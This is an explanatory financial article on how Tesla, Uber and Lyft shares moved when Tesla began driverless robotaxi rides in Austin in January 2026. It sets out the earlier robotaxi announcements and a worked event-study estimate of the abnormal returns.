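# How Tesla, Uber and Lyft shares reacted to Tesla's driverless robotaxi rides in Austin, January 2026

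## The companies, the safety monitor and how share prices respond to news

On 22 January 2026, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced that the company had begun carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in robotaxis (self-driving taxis) with no Tesla employee in the car to monitor the driving. Tesla's shares rose about 4% that day, while shares in the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft fell more than 3% during trading before recovering part of the loss, according to Bloomberg News' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026).

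### What Tesla sold, and what investors hoped it would sell

Tesla makes most of its money by selling electric cars. It took in $94.8 billion in 2025, and $69.5 billion of that came from cars: sales, leases and about $2 billion of regulatory credits, which other carmakers buy to meet emission rules. Batteries and solar equipment brought in $12.8 billion. The rest was repairs, used cars, paid charging, insurance and the like. (These figures come from Tesla's *Form 10-K* (2025), the annual report that it files with the US securities regulator.)

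Tesla's car business was shrinking. Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, reported on 2 January that Tesla delivered 1,636,129 cars in 2025, 9% fewer than the year before, and that deliveries fell 15% in the last quarter. Michigan Public (2026), a public radio broadcaster, blamed the sales slump on a damaged brand and on competition, particularly from China. Profit fell more steeply than sales, from $7.1 billion to $3.8 billion. Part of the drop came from higher spending on research and development, which rose 41% to $6.4 billion. Tesla attributed most of that increase to AI and other new programmes.

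Even so, Tesla was worth more than any other carmaker, about $1.53 trillion in mid-December 2025. Much of that value rested on hopes for self-driving and humanoid robots, according to Reuters' *Tesla shares jump as Musk confirms driverless robotaxi testing* (2025), while most of its revenue and profit still came from cars. Tesla encourages this view of itself, and in early 2026 was calling itself a "physical AI company".

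Of the hopes for Tesla, Robotaxi was the closest to being a business. Tesla opened the ride service in Austin in June 2025 with modified Model Y cars, and plans to move it to the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. The service was tiny. Tesla said in a post about its fourth-quarter results that paying passengers had travelled just over 600,000 miles in total. At an assumed fare of $3 a mile, that is $1.8 million, about what the whole company took in every ten minutes of 2025.

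Tesla also sells car owners driving software called Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite the name, the version on sale in January 2026 required a driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. Fortune (2026) reported 1.1 million FSD subscriptions for 2025, up 38% from 800,000. According to Tesla's post, subscriptions more than doubled, so the two figures probably measure different things (the 1.1 million may include people who bought the software outright). The bet is that owners would pay much more for software that let them stop watching the road, and that the same software could run a taxi fleet.

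Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, was the furthest off. Tesla's annual report describes it as "in development", and nobody could buy one. Tesla is using what it learns from self-driving to build the robot, so investors who see the cars improve may also think better of the robot's chances. But Musk posted on 22 January that solving real-world AI for Optimus would be 100 times harder than for cars.

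Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at the financial site Investing.com, said in a news report carried by LexisNexis that Tesla was asking investors to back possible income from self-driving before car sales recovered. He said this made the pace of the rollout a better indicator than deliveries.

### What Uber and Lyft sell

Uber and Lyft run marketplaces in which a passenger requests a ride through an app, a driver with their own car accepts, and the company keeps part of the fare. Uber also does this for meals and groceries. Uber reported that its customers spent $54.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, with $27.4 billion going to rides, $25.4 billion to deliveries and the rest to freight.

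Lyft is far smaller than Uber and has no similar delivery business to support it. The Information, a technology news site, put spending on Uber in 2024 at roughly ten times spending on Lyft. Lyft's margins are also thin. It reported 945.5 million rides in 2025 and $528.8 million in adjusted EBITDA (a measure of operating profit that leaves out interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs), or about 56 cents a ride.

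A car without a driver threatens this business in two ways. First, the driver's pay is a large part of the cost of a ride, so a company that doesn't need drivers can undercut one that does. Second, drivers are a good part of what Uber and Lyft have to offer. Lyft lists its ability to attract and keep them among its business risks, in a filing reproduced in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. It takes years and a lot of money to build a pool of drivers big enough that a car is always a few minutes away, but Tesla can build its supply of cars in a factory and take bookings through its own app.

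It was unclear whether robotaxi owners would find their own passengers or pay Uber and Lyft to find them. Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, told shareholders that self-driving cars were "coming like a tidal wave" and that his job was to make sure Lyft rode it. Robotaxis had not yet hurt Uber's American rides business, but investors who sold in January were worried about later years. Uber reported that in late 2025 trips on UberX, its standard service, were growing at their fastest rate in more than two years.

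### The employee in the front seat

When Tesla opened the Austin service, each car carried a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. The monitor was there to step in if the software made a mistake, according to a Business Insider report excerpted in Briefly's *Tesla launches robotaxi rides without a human chaperone in Austin* (2026). Tesla reported nine crashes to regulators over six months of 2025, from a small fleet. In December it began to test a few cars with nobody inside. On 22 January, members of the public could start riding without a monitor, though only in "a few" cars, as Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that day. The other cars kept their monitors, and he said the mix would shift over time.

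The monitor matters to investors because the monitor's pay reduces what Tesla earns on each ride. Suppose a robotaxi collects $30 an hour in fares and the monitor costs $25 an hour (both numbers are invented for the example). That leaves $5 an hour for the car, electricity, cleaning and insurance, so the service almost certainly loses money. Without the monitor, the full $30 can go toward those bills. In one respect, a monitored robotaxi is a worse business than an ordinary Uber, because Uber drivers supply their own cars.

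A robotaxi service with an employee in every car is also expensive to expand. Musk said in late January that Tesla was running 500 robotaxis across Austin and San Francisco, Fortune reported. If each worked 16 hours a day with an employee aboard, Tesla would have to fill 1,000 eight-hour shifts a day. A fleet of 50,000 cars would need 100,000. Copying the software into another car costs little, but that advantage is worth very little while every extra car needs extra staff.

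A robotaxi without a safety monitor still needs people to clean it, charge it and help it when it gets stuck. Tesla's annual report lists "teleoperations" (help from a distance) among the things it is building for the service. The labour cost per car depends on how many cars each worker can look after. For example, one person on $25 an hour who supervises 20 cars from a desk costs $1.25 per car per hour.

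By that measure, the first unsupervised cars had saved nothing. Tesla uses "unsupervised" to mean that no monitor is in the car, though people could still be watching from elsewhere. The Drive (2026), a motoring site, reported that safety monitors were following the cars in chase cars, so a single ride could require a second vehicle and its crew. Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors on 28 January that the fleet was still in an "early phase", with a lot of testing to do. The rides gave investors evidence about whether Tesla could ever reach one worker for every 20 cars.

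### The market terms

An invented company with 100 million shares, each trading at $50, will do for most of the vocabulary.

Its **market value** is the number of shares times the price, so $5 billion. Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly filing, lists about 3.33 billion shares in October 2025. At the mid-December price of about $459, that gives the $1.53 trillion that Reuters reported. By 23 January 2026 the count was 3.75 billion. Most of the difference is a grant of 424 million shares to Musk in November, recorded in PortfolioSavvy's *Elon Musk* (2025), a copy of the official disclosure. He keeps those shares only if Tesla meets a series of targets. At the same share price, the larger count gives $1.72 trillion, so two correct market values for Tesla can differ by an eighth, depending on whether they include the grant.

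If a share closed at $50 yesterday, trades at $52 at noon and closes at $51 today, its **intraday move** at noon is 4% and its **closing move** is 2%. News stories written before the market closes can only give the intraday move. Bloomberg reported that Tesla shares had risen as much as 4% on 22 January as of 2:30 p.m. in New York. *Tesla begins limited driverless Robotaxi service in Austin*, from CBT News, an outlet for car dealers, gives a rise of 4.2% without a time of day.

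The **price-to-earnings ratio**, or P/E, is the share price divided by a year's profit per share. A $50 share in a company that earns $2 a share has a P/E of 25. Tesla earned $1.08 a share in 2025, so at $459 its P/E was about 425, meaning the company would need about 425 years at that rate of profit to earn what the share cost. Investors who pay such a price expect profit to grow enormously. The ratio somewhat overstates how expensive the shares are, because Tesla's 2025 profit is after the cost of developing robotaxis and Optimus but includes almost none of the income they might bring.

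A **price target** is an analyst's estimate of what a share should be worth, usually in a year's time. An analyst who sets a $60 target for a $50 share expects it to rise 20%. The research firm Morningstar publishes a similar figure, called a "fair value estimate", and raised Tesla's in *Tesla Earnings* after the results of 28 January.

A **catalyst** is an event that investors expect to move the price when it happens. Suppose the invented company plans to demonstrate a new product in March. If traders buy at $50 in February because they think a success would raise the share price to $52, the demonstration is their catalyst. If all of them are certain that it will succeed, they will have bid the price up to $52 beforehand. The success is then **priced in**, and the price doesn't move on the day.

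### Why small news can move a share, and expected news may not

A share is a claim on all of a company's future profits, and this year's are usually a small part of the total. Say the invented company's existing business is worth $30 a share. The new product, if it works, will add another $100, and investors give it a 20% chance:

$30 + 0.20 × $100 = $50

If the demonstration goes well and investors raise the chance to 22%, the share should be worth $52, a rise of 4%, even though the company has sold no units and its profit for the year hasn't changed. If the demonstration fails, they might cut the chance to 2%, which would make the share worth $32.

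How far the share moves on the day depends on what investors expected of the demonstration, since the price beforehand is an average of $52 and $32, weighted by how likely each seemed:

| Chance investors gave a successful demonstration | Price before | Move if it succeeds | Move if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $42 | +24% | −24% |
| 90% | $50 | +4% | −36% |
| 100% | $52 | none | −38% |

The demonstration is the same in every row, and so is the price after a success.

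A share's price also depends on when investors expect a payoff. To an investor who wants a return of 8% a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $46 today, and $100 due in nine years is worth about $50. So news that only brings a payoff forward by a year can still raise the price.

A 4% rise on Tesla's $1.53 trillion market value is about $61 billion, sixteen times the company's 2025 profit. A few cars in Austin could not have earned a noticeable fraction of that. But if investors believed that successful robotaxis would add, say, $2 trillion to Tesla's value, raising their estimate of the chance of success by three percentage points would account for nearly all of the rise. This makes such a rise defensible but not necessarily correct, because nobody can observe what probability investors assign, and anyone free to choose the probabilities could justify almost any move with the same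 arithmetic.

Tesla's results on 28 January are an example of bad news that was already priced in. Profit for the year had fallen 46%, but Michigan Public called this "not exactly a surprise", as Tesla had published its weak deliveries nearly four weeks earlier. The shares rose in after-hours trading, which Morningstar attributed to Tesla's plans to expand its ride service to more cities and mass-produce robots.

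Shares can still rise on good news that was expected. On 15 December 2025 Tesla shares rose as much as 4.9% after Musk confirmed the tests with empty cars, even though Seth Goldstein, who follows Tesla for Morningstar, said the news was in line with what his firm had expected. Other investors may not have shared that expectation, and an event that most people expect can still be uncertain. Investors had good reason to doubt Musk's forecasts. In July 2025 he estimated that half the US population might have access to driverless Tesla rides by the end of the year, but no paying passenger had taken one by then.

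## Earlier robotaxi announcements and the share moves they caused, October 2024 to early January 2026

Investors were trading on Tesla's robotaxi plans well over a year before the first safety monitor left a car. On 11 July 2024, Tesla's shares closed 8.4% lower on news that the company had postponed its robotaxi unveiling from August to October. The shares had risen for 11 days in a row before that, adding more than $257 billion to Tesla's market value. Fortune (2024) attributed part of that rise to optimism about the event.

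### The Cybercab unveiling, October 2024

Musk showed the Cybercab on the night of Thursday 10 October 2024, at a film studio near Los Angeles. He said it would cost less than $30,000 and that Tesla hoped to be producing it before 2027. He also expected Model 3 and Model Y cars to drive unsupervised in Texas and California during 2025, according to CNBC's *Tesla shares drop 9% after Cybercab robotaxi reveal 'underwhelmed' investors* (2024).

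Tesla presented a car, a price and a rough timetable, but investors had hoped for more. Barclays analysts complained that Tesla gave no data on whether its driving software was improving, and Morgan Stanley analysts had wanted to hear how the ride service would make money. Tesla shares closed nearly 9% lower the next day, at $217.80.

Uber shares rose 10.81% and Lyft shares 9.59%, according to The National (2024). These look like closing figures, since the one for Lyft agrees with the closing price of $13.60 in Zacks' *Lyft (LYFT) Soars 9.6%* (2024). Rogelberg (2024), in *Uber and Lyft are the big winners from Tesla’s underwhelming Cybercab reveal*, reported smaller moves, with Uber up 8%, Lyft up more than 9% and Tesla down just over 7%, but she was writing at 2:24 p.m., more than an hour and a half before the market closed.

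The shares rose because Tesla had shown its plan and it looked years away. John Colantuoni, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, called this a "best-case outcome for Uber". Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo told Rogelberg that Tesla could be a bigger danger to ride-hailing than Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, because a Waymo car cost about $200,000. But he thought the threat would stay abstract until Tesla named a date and a city.

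### Waymo's Miami plan, December 2024

Eight weeks later, on 5 December 2024, Waymo announced that it was coming to Miami. Liedtke (2024), in *Waymo, formerly Google’s self-driving car project, is coming to Miami*, described the move as speeding up an expansion already under way. Waymo was already running a robotaxi business elsewhere. It planned to get its cars used to Miami's streets in 2025 and take passengers in 2026.

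Uber fell 9.60% and Lyft 10.09% that day, according to Kavout, an investment site. The Uber figure is consistent with *Stock Market Update* (2024), a Briefing.com bulletin that had the share down 9.23% at 2:30 p.m. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell just 0.2%, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 12/5/2024* (2024). Nearly all of each fall was therefore an **abnormal return**, the part of a share's move that the market's own move doesn't account for.

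Uber fell by about $7 a share, or more than $14 billion in market value based on the roughly 2.1 billion shares outstanding a year later. That is a large loss over one city, so investors must have been thinking about how fast Waymo would reach others.

Tesla's shares rose the same day. Schwab Network's *Stock Market Today* (2024) attributed the rise to a Tesla engineer's statement that the Cybercab would need only half as many parts as a Model 3, so the Miami news was probably not the cause.

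That afternoon, Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, wrote that Uber and Lyft had jumped about 10% in October because Tesla's event was a dud, and had now dropped 10% because of the Miami news. He thought it made no sense for the shares to move that much on every new data point when the shift to self-driving would take years.

### The Austin launch with monitors, June 2025

In late January 2025 Musk gave the date and city that Gawrelski had asked for, telling investors on a call transcribed by Fortune (2025) that Tesla would launch unsupervised driving in Austin by June. Uber and Lyft shares hardly moved. Sherwood News' *Waymo’s gain is Uber and Lyft’s pain* described them as "slipping" and attributed this mostly to Waymo, which had just announced that it was taking its cars to San Diego and Las Vegas. On 29 May, when Musk said the Austin launch was ahead of schedule, both stocks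 were down about 4%, Sherwood News reported.

Tesla opened the service on Sunday 22 June. It used 10 to 20 Model Ys, covered about ten square miles and charged a flat fare of $4.20 to influencers and Tesla fans whom the company had picked, according to Quartz's *Tesla finally launched its robotaxis. Here's Wall Street's reaction so far*. For the first time, people were paying for rides in Teslas that drove themselves. Musk had promised in January that the rides would be unsupervised, but each car had a monitor aboard and a remote operator on standby.

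Tesla closed 8.23% higher at $348.68 on Monday, according to *Tesla (TSLA) Soars 8.23% on Successful Robotaxi Launch* (Ballesteros, 2025). The 10% rise reported in KSL's *Tesla shares soar after first robotaxi rides hit the road in Austin* is an intraday figure.

Investors had known the month since January. TradingView's *TSLA* noted that the shares had already gained more than 40% since the Cybercab event, mostly on hopes for self-driving. Joseph Spak of UBS said the robotaxi opportunity was already priced in and set a price target of $215, about 38% below Monday's close. Tom Narayan of RBC Capital Markets found the investors he spoke to "mostly neutral".

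The shares rose 8% anyway, probably because the launch could have gone badly and didn't. Ronald Jewsikow of Guggenheim, who thought the shares too expensive, still wrote that "uneventful is a good outcome". A crash on the first day would have been a disaster for Tesla, and by Monday morning investors could stop worrying about that. Some may also have doubted that Musk would keep to his date.

Uber closed up more than 7% on 24 June after it began offering Waymo robotaxi rides in Atlanta, according to MarketBeat's *Uber and Tesla Surge on Robotaxis, Analyst Touts Texas Rides*. On 17 September it fell 4.99% to $92.95 on news that Waymo had teamed up with Lyft to offer rides in Nashville, according to *Uber Technologies (UBER) Falls on Lyft-Waymo Expansion Deal* (Ballesteros, 2025). Investors evidently cared a good deal about whose app passengers would use.

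### Tests with nobody in the car, December 2025

On December 10, 2025, Waymo reported more than 14 million rides so far that year, over three times as many as in 2024, and forecast a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Uber closed down 5.5% that day, and Lyft lost 6.7%. Asianet Newsable (2025) called Uber the day's worst performer in the S&P 500.

On Sunday 14 December, Musk posted that Tesla was testing in Austin "with no occupants in the car". Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, responded to a video of an apparently empty Tesla with "And so it begins!" (Raghunath, 2025, *Tesla Stock Surges to 2025 High As it Tests Driverless Cars*). The tests earned no money and weren't open to the public, but they showed investors that Tesla trusted the software enough to let a car drive on a public road with nobody aboard to stop it.

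On Monday Tesla's shares rose as much as 4.9%, to $481.37, a price they had reached by 10:16 a.m. in New York, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Shares Headed for Record for First Time in a Year* (2025). They closed at $475.31, up 3.6%, according to Sun's *Tesla Shares Surge Over 3% to Year-High* (2025). On Tuesday they passed $489 and broke a record that had stood for a year, according to CNBC's *Tesla stock hits record as Wall Street rallies around robotaxi hype* (2025).

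Uber fell 3.8% on the Monday, from $85.11 to $81.86, according to the market-data site Stock Alarm. Lyft fell 6.4% to $19.07, according to Barchart's *Why Lyft (LYFT) Shares Are Getting Obliterated Today*, which attributed the fall to the Tesla tests and quoted an analyst at the broker Wedbush on the threat to Lyft. Stock Alarm lists Lyft's close five cents higher, a fall of 6.1%. Alphabet also slipped a little in early trading, but Molla, in *Tesla jumps while Uber and Lyft dive*, wasn't sure that Tesla had anything to do with it.

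### Whether Uber and Lyft really swing 10% on every headline

Here are the main share moves. The intraday figures for Uber and Lyft are the fall to the day's lowest price for December 2025 and the move as of about 2:30 p.m. for the 2024 events.

| Date | News | Intraday move | Closing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Oct 2024 | Tesla unveils the Cybercab | Tesla −7%, Uber +8%, Lyft +9% | Tesla −9%, Uber +10.8%, Lyft +9.6% |
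| 5 Dec 2024 | Waymo announces its Miami plan | Uber −9.2% | Uber −9.6%, Lyft −10.1% |
| 23 June 2025 | Tesla has opened in Austin, with monitors | Tesla +10% | Tesla +8.2% |
| 24 June 2025 | Uber offers Waymo rides in Atlanta | | Uber +7% |
| 17 Sept 2025 | Lyft and Waymo announce Nashville | | Uber −5.0% |
| 10 Dec 2025 | Waymo reports its rides for the year | Uber −7.1%, Lyft −9.2% | Uber −5.5%, Lyft −6.7% |
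| 15 Dec 2025 | Musk has confirmed tests with empty cars | Tesla +4.9%, Uber −4.6%, Lyft −8.6% | Tesla +3.6%, Uber −3.8%, Lyft −6.4% |

Peers was right about the size of the four moves he complained about, which were all between 9.6% and 10.8% at the close. But he was generalising from two days. The later closing moves in the table were all below 10%, and most were between 4% and 7%. Even these probably overstate the usual reaction, since journalists seldom write about headlines that don't move the shares.

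Lyft shares often make large moves. Barchart counted 28 of more than 5% in the year to mid-December 2025, or about one every nine trading days. On 20 November 2025, Lyft fell 6.8% and Uber 6.9%, more than either lost on the day of the Tesla tests. Barchart attributed Lyft's drop to worry about interest rates.

His other complaint was that the moves made no sense, and for 2024 he has a decent case. Suppose investors believe that robotaxis would halve Uber's value, and give that a 20% chance. For the share to fall 9.6%, they'd have to raise the chance to about 37%. It is hard to see how a plan for one city, more than a year off, could justify that. A fall of 3.8%, as on 15 December 2025, only needs the chance to go from 20% to 27%. That seems a reasonable response to a second company taking the people out of its cars. (The starting numbers are guesses.)

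If a share price overreacts to news, the move ought to reverse. Uber's two moves in 2024, a gain of 10.8% and then a loss of 9.6%, almost exactly cancelled out. Uber also recovered from the Nashville news within two trading days, closing at $98.51 on 19 September 2025. Lyft didn't recover from the news of the Tesla tests, and closed at $18.49 on 21 January 2026, lower than on the day of that news. This isn't conclusive, because many other things affected the shares in between, but it suggests that Peers's complaint fits 2024 better than December 2025.

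JPMorgan analyst Douglas Anmuth put the point more mildly, saying in Transport Topics' *Uber Faces Rising Pressure From Expanding AV Rivals* that the risk of self-driving headlines "creates ongoing volatility" in Uber's shares. The table shows this volatility.

### The missed deadline, and what investors knew by January

Musk had a poor record with deadlines. In 2019, he promised more than a million robotaxis on the road by 2020. In April 2025, he told investors that Tesla was on track to offer fully autonomous paid rides in Austin in June and in many other cities by the end of the year, according to IBTimes UK's *From 1,500 Cars to Just 30*. The rides that began in Austin in June had monitors on board.

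After that, Musk made promises about removing the safety monitors. In September he posted that there "should be no safety driver by end of year". In October he narrowed this to "at least large parts of Austin", according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. In December he told a hackathon at xAI, his AI company, that driverless operation was "pretty much solved" and that robotaxis would be running in Austin with nobody in them in about three weeks.

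Tesla ended 2025 without offering the public a driverless ride. Two days before the end of the year, only Tesla employees, friends of the company and Musk himself were known to have taken one, according to Sherwood News' *Tesla has two days to remove Robotaxi safety drivers in Austin*. Musk had also promised 1,500 robotaxis in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area by the end of the year, but the website Robotaxi Tracker counted about 160.

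Tesla began public rides without a monitor three weeks late and in only a few cars, so it still hadn't done what Musk promised in October.

For an investor who wants 8% a year, a three-week delay by itself makes a distant payoff worth only about half a percent less. The delay matters more if it means the cars weren't ready, and there were reasons to think they weren't. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said that the seven collisions Tesla had reported by mid-October were too many for such a small fleet, especially with a monitor in each car to prevent crashes. Musk's own explanation in October was that Tesla was being "paranoid" because a single accident would make headlines worldwide.

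Still, anyone who followed Tesla in January 2026 knew that it was going to remove the safety monitors. Musk had said so repeatedly, and the company had been testing empty cars on public roads since mid-December. Bloomberg's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) mentioned those tests when the rides started. Investors had therefore already received a good part of the news on 15 December. On 22 January they learned that Tesla was now willing to put members of the public in the cars, and that the rides had started that week instead of in March or June.

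How big a part depends on the odds that investors gave to public rides before and after the tests. As an invented example, suppose that driverless public rides, if they came soon, would add $40 to a Tesla share, and that the December tests raised the chance of this from 40% to 80%. The share should then have gained $16 on 15 December, which is about what it did gain, and the start of the rides would add only the remaining $8. But if the missed deadline had then lowered the chance to 60%, the start would add $16. A missed deadline therefore leaves more room for a rise when the event finally happens.

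The shares were also no longer near their December peak. They closed at $438.07 on 2 January, after Tesla published weak fourth-quarter deliveries, according to The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, Jan. 2* (2026). That was about $21 below their price on the last trading day before investors heard about the tests. The fall is poor evidence that investors had stopped expecting Tesla to remove the monitors, because it also followed bad news about car sales.

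## The announcement and the share moves of 22 January 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on Thursday 22 January, Musk said that self-driving was "essentially a solved problem at this point". He also said he hoped to win approval for Tesla's supervised driving software, which requires a driver to watch the road, in Europe the next month and in China at about the same time. *Tesla Starts Driverless Robotaxi In Austin* (Shaikh, 2026) reported these remarks and added that the Dutch regulator had confirmed the February date, though it could still slip. Musk had already called driverless operation "pretty much solved" in December, so investors probably learned little new from his appearance.

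That afternoon, Musk wrote on X, "Just started Tesla Robotaxi drives in Austin with no safety monitor in the car," and shared a video from a former Tesla AI engineer. In the same post, he congratulated Tesla's AI team and recruited for it. Tesla's own account described the trip as a "full unsupervised" ride, although Shaikh noticed chase cars following the robotaxi in the video.

Elluswamy wrote shortly afterwards that Tesla was "starting with a few unsupervised vehicles mixed in with the broader robotaxi fleet". Molla, in *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxis are operating without drivers, sending stock higher*, put the whole Austin fleet at roughly 50 cars. Ethan McKenna, who runs the website Robotaxi Tracker, estimated that two or three of them were driving without a monitor.

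### Tesla's price through the afternoon

News reports gave Tesla's rise as 3.9%, 4% or 4.2%, depending on when they took the price and how they rounded it. Shaikh reports a close of $449.36, up 4.15%, which implies a close of about $431.45 on Wednesday. CBT News gives the same closing price and rounds the rise to 4.2%. Asianet Newsable rounds it to 4% and calls the day Tesla's best in two months. A 3.9% rise would put the price at about $448.28, below the close, so that figure must come from earlier in the day.

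| When (New York time) | Tesla's price | Change from Wednesday's close |
|---|---|---|
| After both posts, exact time unknown | about $446.55 | +3.5% |
| 2:25 p.m. | $447.85 | +3.8% |
| Highest price by 2:30 p.m. | about $448.70 | +4% |
| Thursday's close | $449.36 | +4.15% |
| Friday's close | $449.06 | +4.1% |

The first row is from Molla and the third is from Bloomberg News. The 2:25 p.m. price is from Omotosho's *Why Tesla (TSLA) Stock Is Up Today* (2026).

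Molla wrote that Tesla was "extending its gains" after Musk's post, so the shares were already up before it. Bloomberg reported that they then reached their highest price of the day so far. Some of the 4.15% gain therefore came before the post and some after, but these reports don't give the split. The earlier part can't be a response to the post, though it could be a response to Davos, the video that Musk shared, or the rising market.

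Elluswamy's statement did not visibly hurt Tesla's share price. It had been public for more than an hour when the shares closed at $449.36, so buyers could have known by then that Tesla had removed the monitors from only "a few" cars. This fits the idea that investors were responding to evidence about the technology.

The gain also held on Friday, when Tesla slipped by just 30 cents, according to Trendlyne's *Tesla Inc*. But the shares were still about $26 below their close on 15 December, the first trading day after Musk confirmed the tests with empty cars.

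### Uber and Lyft

Uber and Lyft both recovered part of their intraday falls of more than 3%. Lyft closed at $18.49 on Wednesday, opened at $18.62 on Thursday, and traded between $17.81 and $18.99 before finishing at $18.20, according to Stock Alarm's *Lyft, Inc*. At its low it was down 3.7% from Wednesday's close, and it ended the day down 1.6%, so it recovered more than half of that loss.

A loss of 1.6% is ordinary for Lyft. The shares fell by more than that on 16 of the 50 trading days before 22 January. The day's low, a drop of 3.7%, was not unusual either, as Lyft had fallen at least that far during trading on ten of those 50 days.

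Trading volume was less ordinary. Investors traded 18.2 million Lyft shares on 22 January, compared with a daily average of 11.1 million earlier that month. It was Lyft's busiest trading day since 15 December, when investors were reacting to the Tesla tests. Evidently, many investors thought at first that the news mattered to Lyft but had roughly agreed by the close that it didn't matter much.

Uber closed at $82.56 on Thursday 22 January, as calculated from Trendlyne's *Uber Dividend history*, which lists the share at $82.31 on Friday after a fall of 25 cents. It had closed at $83.72 on Tuesday 20 January, according to Zacks' *Uber Technologies (UBER) Stock Moves -1.33%* (2026), so it lost 1.4% over Wednesday and Thursday together. The exact loss on Thursday is unknown because a reliable close for Wednesday is missing.

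On 22 January Lyft fell 1.6%, compared with about 6% on 15 December, while Tesla rose 4.15%, compared with 3.6%. If investors had learned most of the news from the December tests, both shares should have moved less in January, but only Lyft did. Lyft's investors may have sold early, since the shares had already lost 9% between 12 December and 21 January. Tesla's rise on 22 January may also have had causes other than the rides.

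### How an event study works

Economists use an event study to estimate how much of a share's move a piece of news could account for. The method puts a number on the abnormal return:

abnormal return = share's return − (alpha + beta × market return)

Beta measures how strongly a share tends to move with the market. A share with a beta of 2 typically moves 2% in the same direction when the market moves 1%. Alpha is the share's average daily return that the market's moves don't explain. Researchers normally estimate both from several months of daily returns, stopping shortly before the event so that it doesn't affect the estimates.

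The S&P 500 rose 37.73 points to 6,913.35 on 22 January, according to the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 1/22/2026* (2026). That is a market return of 0.55%.

Setting alpha to zero introduces little error, because even a share that returns 25% more over a year than its beta implies has an alpha of only about 0.1% a day.

For Tesla, Google Finance's *Tesla Inc* listed a beta of 1.74 in November 2026. The market's rise would therefore predict a gain of 1.74 × 0.55%, or about 0.96%. Tesla gained 4.15%, so its abnormal return was:

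4.15% − 0.96% = 3.2%

That beta is not ideal, because Google Finance published it ten months after the event, but using a different one doesn't change the abnormal return much. A beta of 1 gives 3.6%, and a beta of 2.5 gives 2.8%. The market hardly moved that day, so it can't explain much of Tesla's rise.

Lyft's beta has to be a guess. A beta of 2 gives an abnormal return of −2.7%, and betas of 1 and 3 give −2.1% and −3.2%. All three are steeper declines than Lyft's actual 1.6% fall, because the market rose and Lyft should have risen with it.

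The calculation for Uber has to cover both Wednesday and Thursday. The S&P 500 rose 1.7% over the two days, and AlphaPilot's *Uber Technologies, Inc* gives a beta of 1.203 as of 16 January. At that beta, Uber should have gained about 2.1%, but it lost 1.4%, an abnormal return of −3.4%. If Lyft's beta is 2, its abnormal return was also −3.4%, because it should have gained 3.4% but closed at $18.20 on both Tuesday and Thursday.

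### Were these moves unusual?

Tesla shares move every day for reasons that nobody can identify, so the formula gives a nonzero abnormal return on most days. An abnormal return is unusual only if it is large compared with those on other days.

The usual yardstick is the standard deviation of daily returns. If returns follow a bell curve, about two-thirds fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two. Financial sites often publish it as a yearly figure, called volatility, which can be converted to a daily figure by dividing by about 16 (the square root of the number of trading days in a year). Tesla's volatility was 46.7% in the year to August 2026, according to the price history *Tesla Inc. (TSLA)*, so its standard deviation was about 2.9% a day. AlphaQuery's *Uber Technologies, Inc. (UBER)* lists Uber's volatility in early January as 34.5%, or 2.2% a day and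 about 3.1% over two days. Lyft's standard deviation was 3.0% a day, based on closing prices for the 50 trading days before the event.

| Share | Period | Return | Beta | Abnormal return | Standard deviation | Abnormal return in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 22 January | +4.15% | 1.74 | +3.2% | 2.9% | +1.1 |
| Lyft | 22 January | −1.6% | 2 (assumed) | −2.7% | 3.0% | −0.9 |
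| Uber | 21 and 22 January | −1.4% | 1.2 | −3.4% | 3.1% | −1.1 |

None of these moves reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, about two standard deviations. If a share's daily moves follow a bell curve, it rises or falls by at least 1.1 standard deviations on about one day in four.

The period used to measure the standard deviation matters a little. Ticker League's *Lyft (LYFT) daily session stats* gives 4.3% for Lyft since 2019, which would make its move look even smaller, but that period includes days when the share gained or lost more than a third of its value. Omotosho counted 37 Tesla moves of more than 5% in the year to 22 January, about one every seven trading days. Tesla's share price had been less volatile recently, as a rise of 4.15% was its largest in two months. If its standard deviation had dropped to 2%, the abnormal return would be 1.6 standard deviations,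 still below two.

Strictly, the standard deviation used to judge the return should also exclude variation due to the market, because the formula has already removed the market's effect from the return. If the S&P 500 has a standard deviation of 0.8% a day (an assumption), Tesla's drops from 2.9% to about 2.6%. Its result then rises from 1.1 to 1.2 standard deviations, which is still too small to distinguish from normal daily variation.

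Uber could have had the most unusual day of the three. If its shares rose on Wednesday by exactly what their beta predicts, they closed at about $84.88 and then fell 2.7% on Thursday. The whole abnormal return of −3.4% would then have come on Thursday, a move of about 1.6 standard deviations. But this assumes that no news about Uber moved its shares on Wednesday, and they could easily have closed a dollar or two higher or lower.

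The share moves are stronger evidence together than separately. Tesla rose and Lyft fell, as one would expect if investors had become more confident in Tesla's robotaxis. If daily moves follow a bell curve, a share rises by at least 1.1 standard deviations on about one day in seven, and falls by at least 0.9 on between one day in five and one in six. If Tesla and Lyft moved independently, apart from the market's influence on both, both moves would happen on the same day about one day in 40. Uber's fall adds little evidence, because Uber and Lyft usually respond to the same news. The combination is decent evidence that something about robotaxis moved the shares that day, but not that Musk's post was the only cause.

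### What Tesla's rise was worth

Tesla's share price rose by $17.91. Based on the share counts in its filings, that added about $60 billion to its market value excluding Musk's grant, or about $67 billion including it. Financial sites use different counts: Motley Fool Australia gave a market value in early February that implies 3.33 billion shares, while Google Finance listed 3.75 billion outstanding. The smaller count seems better here because Musk may never get to keep the extra shares.

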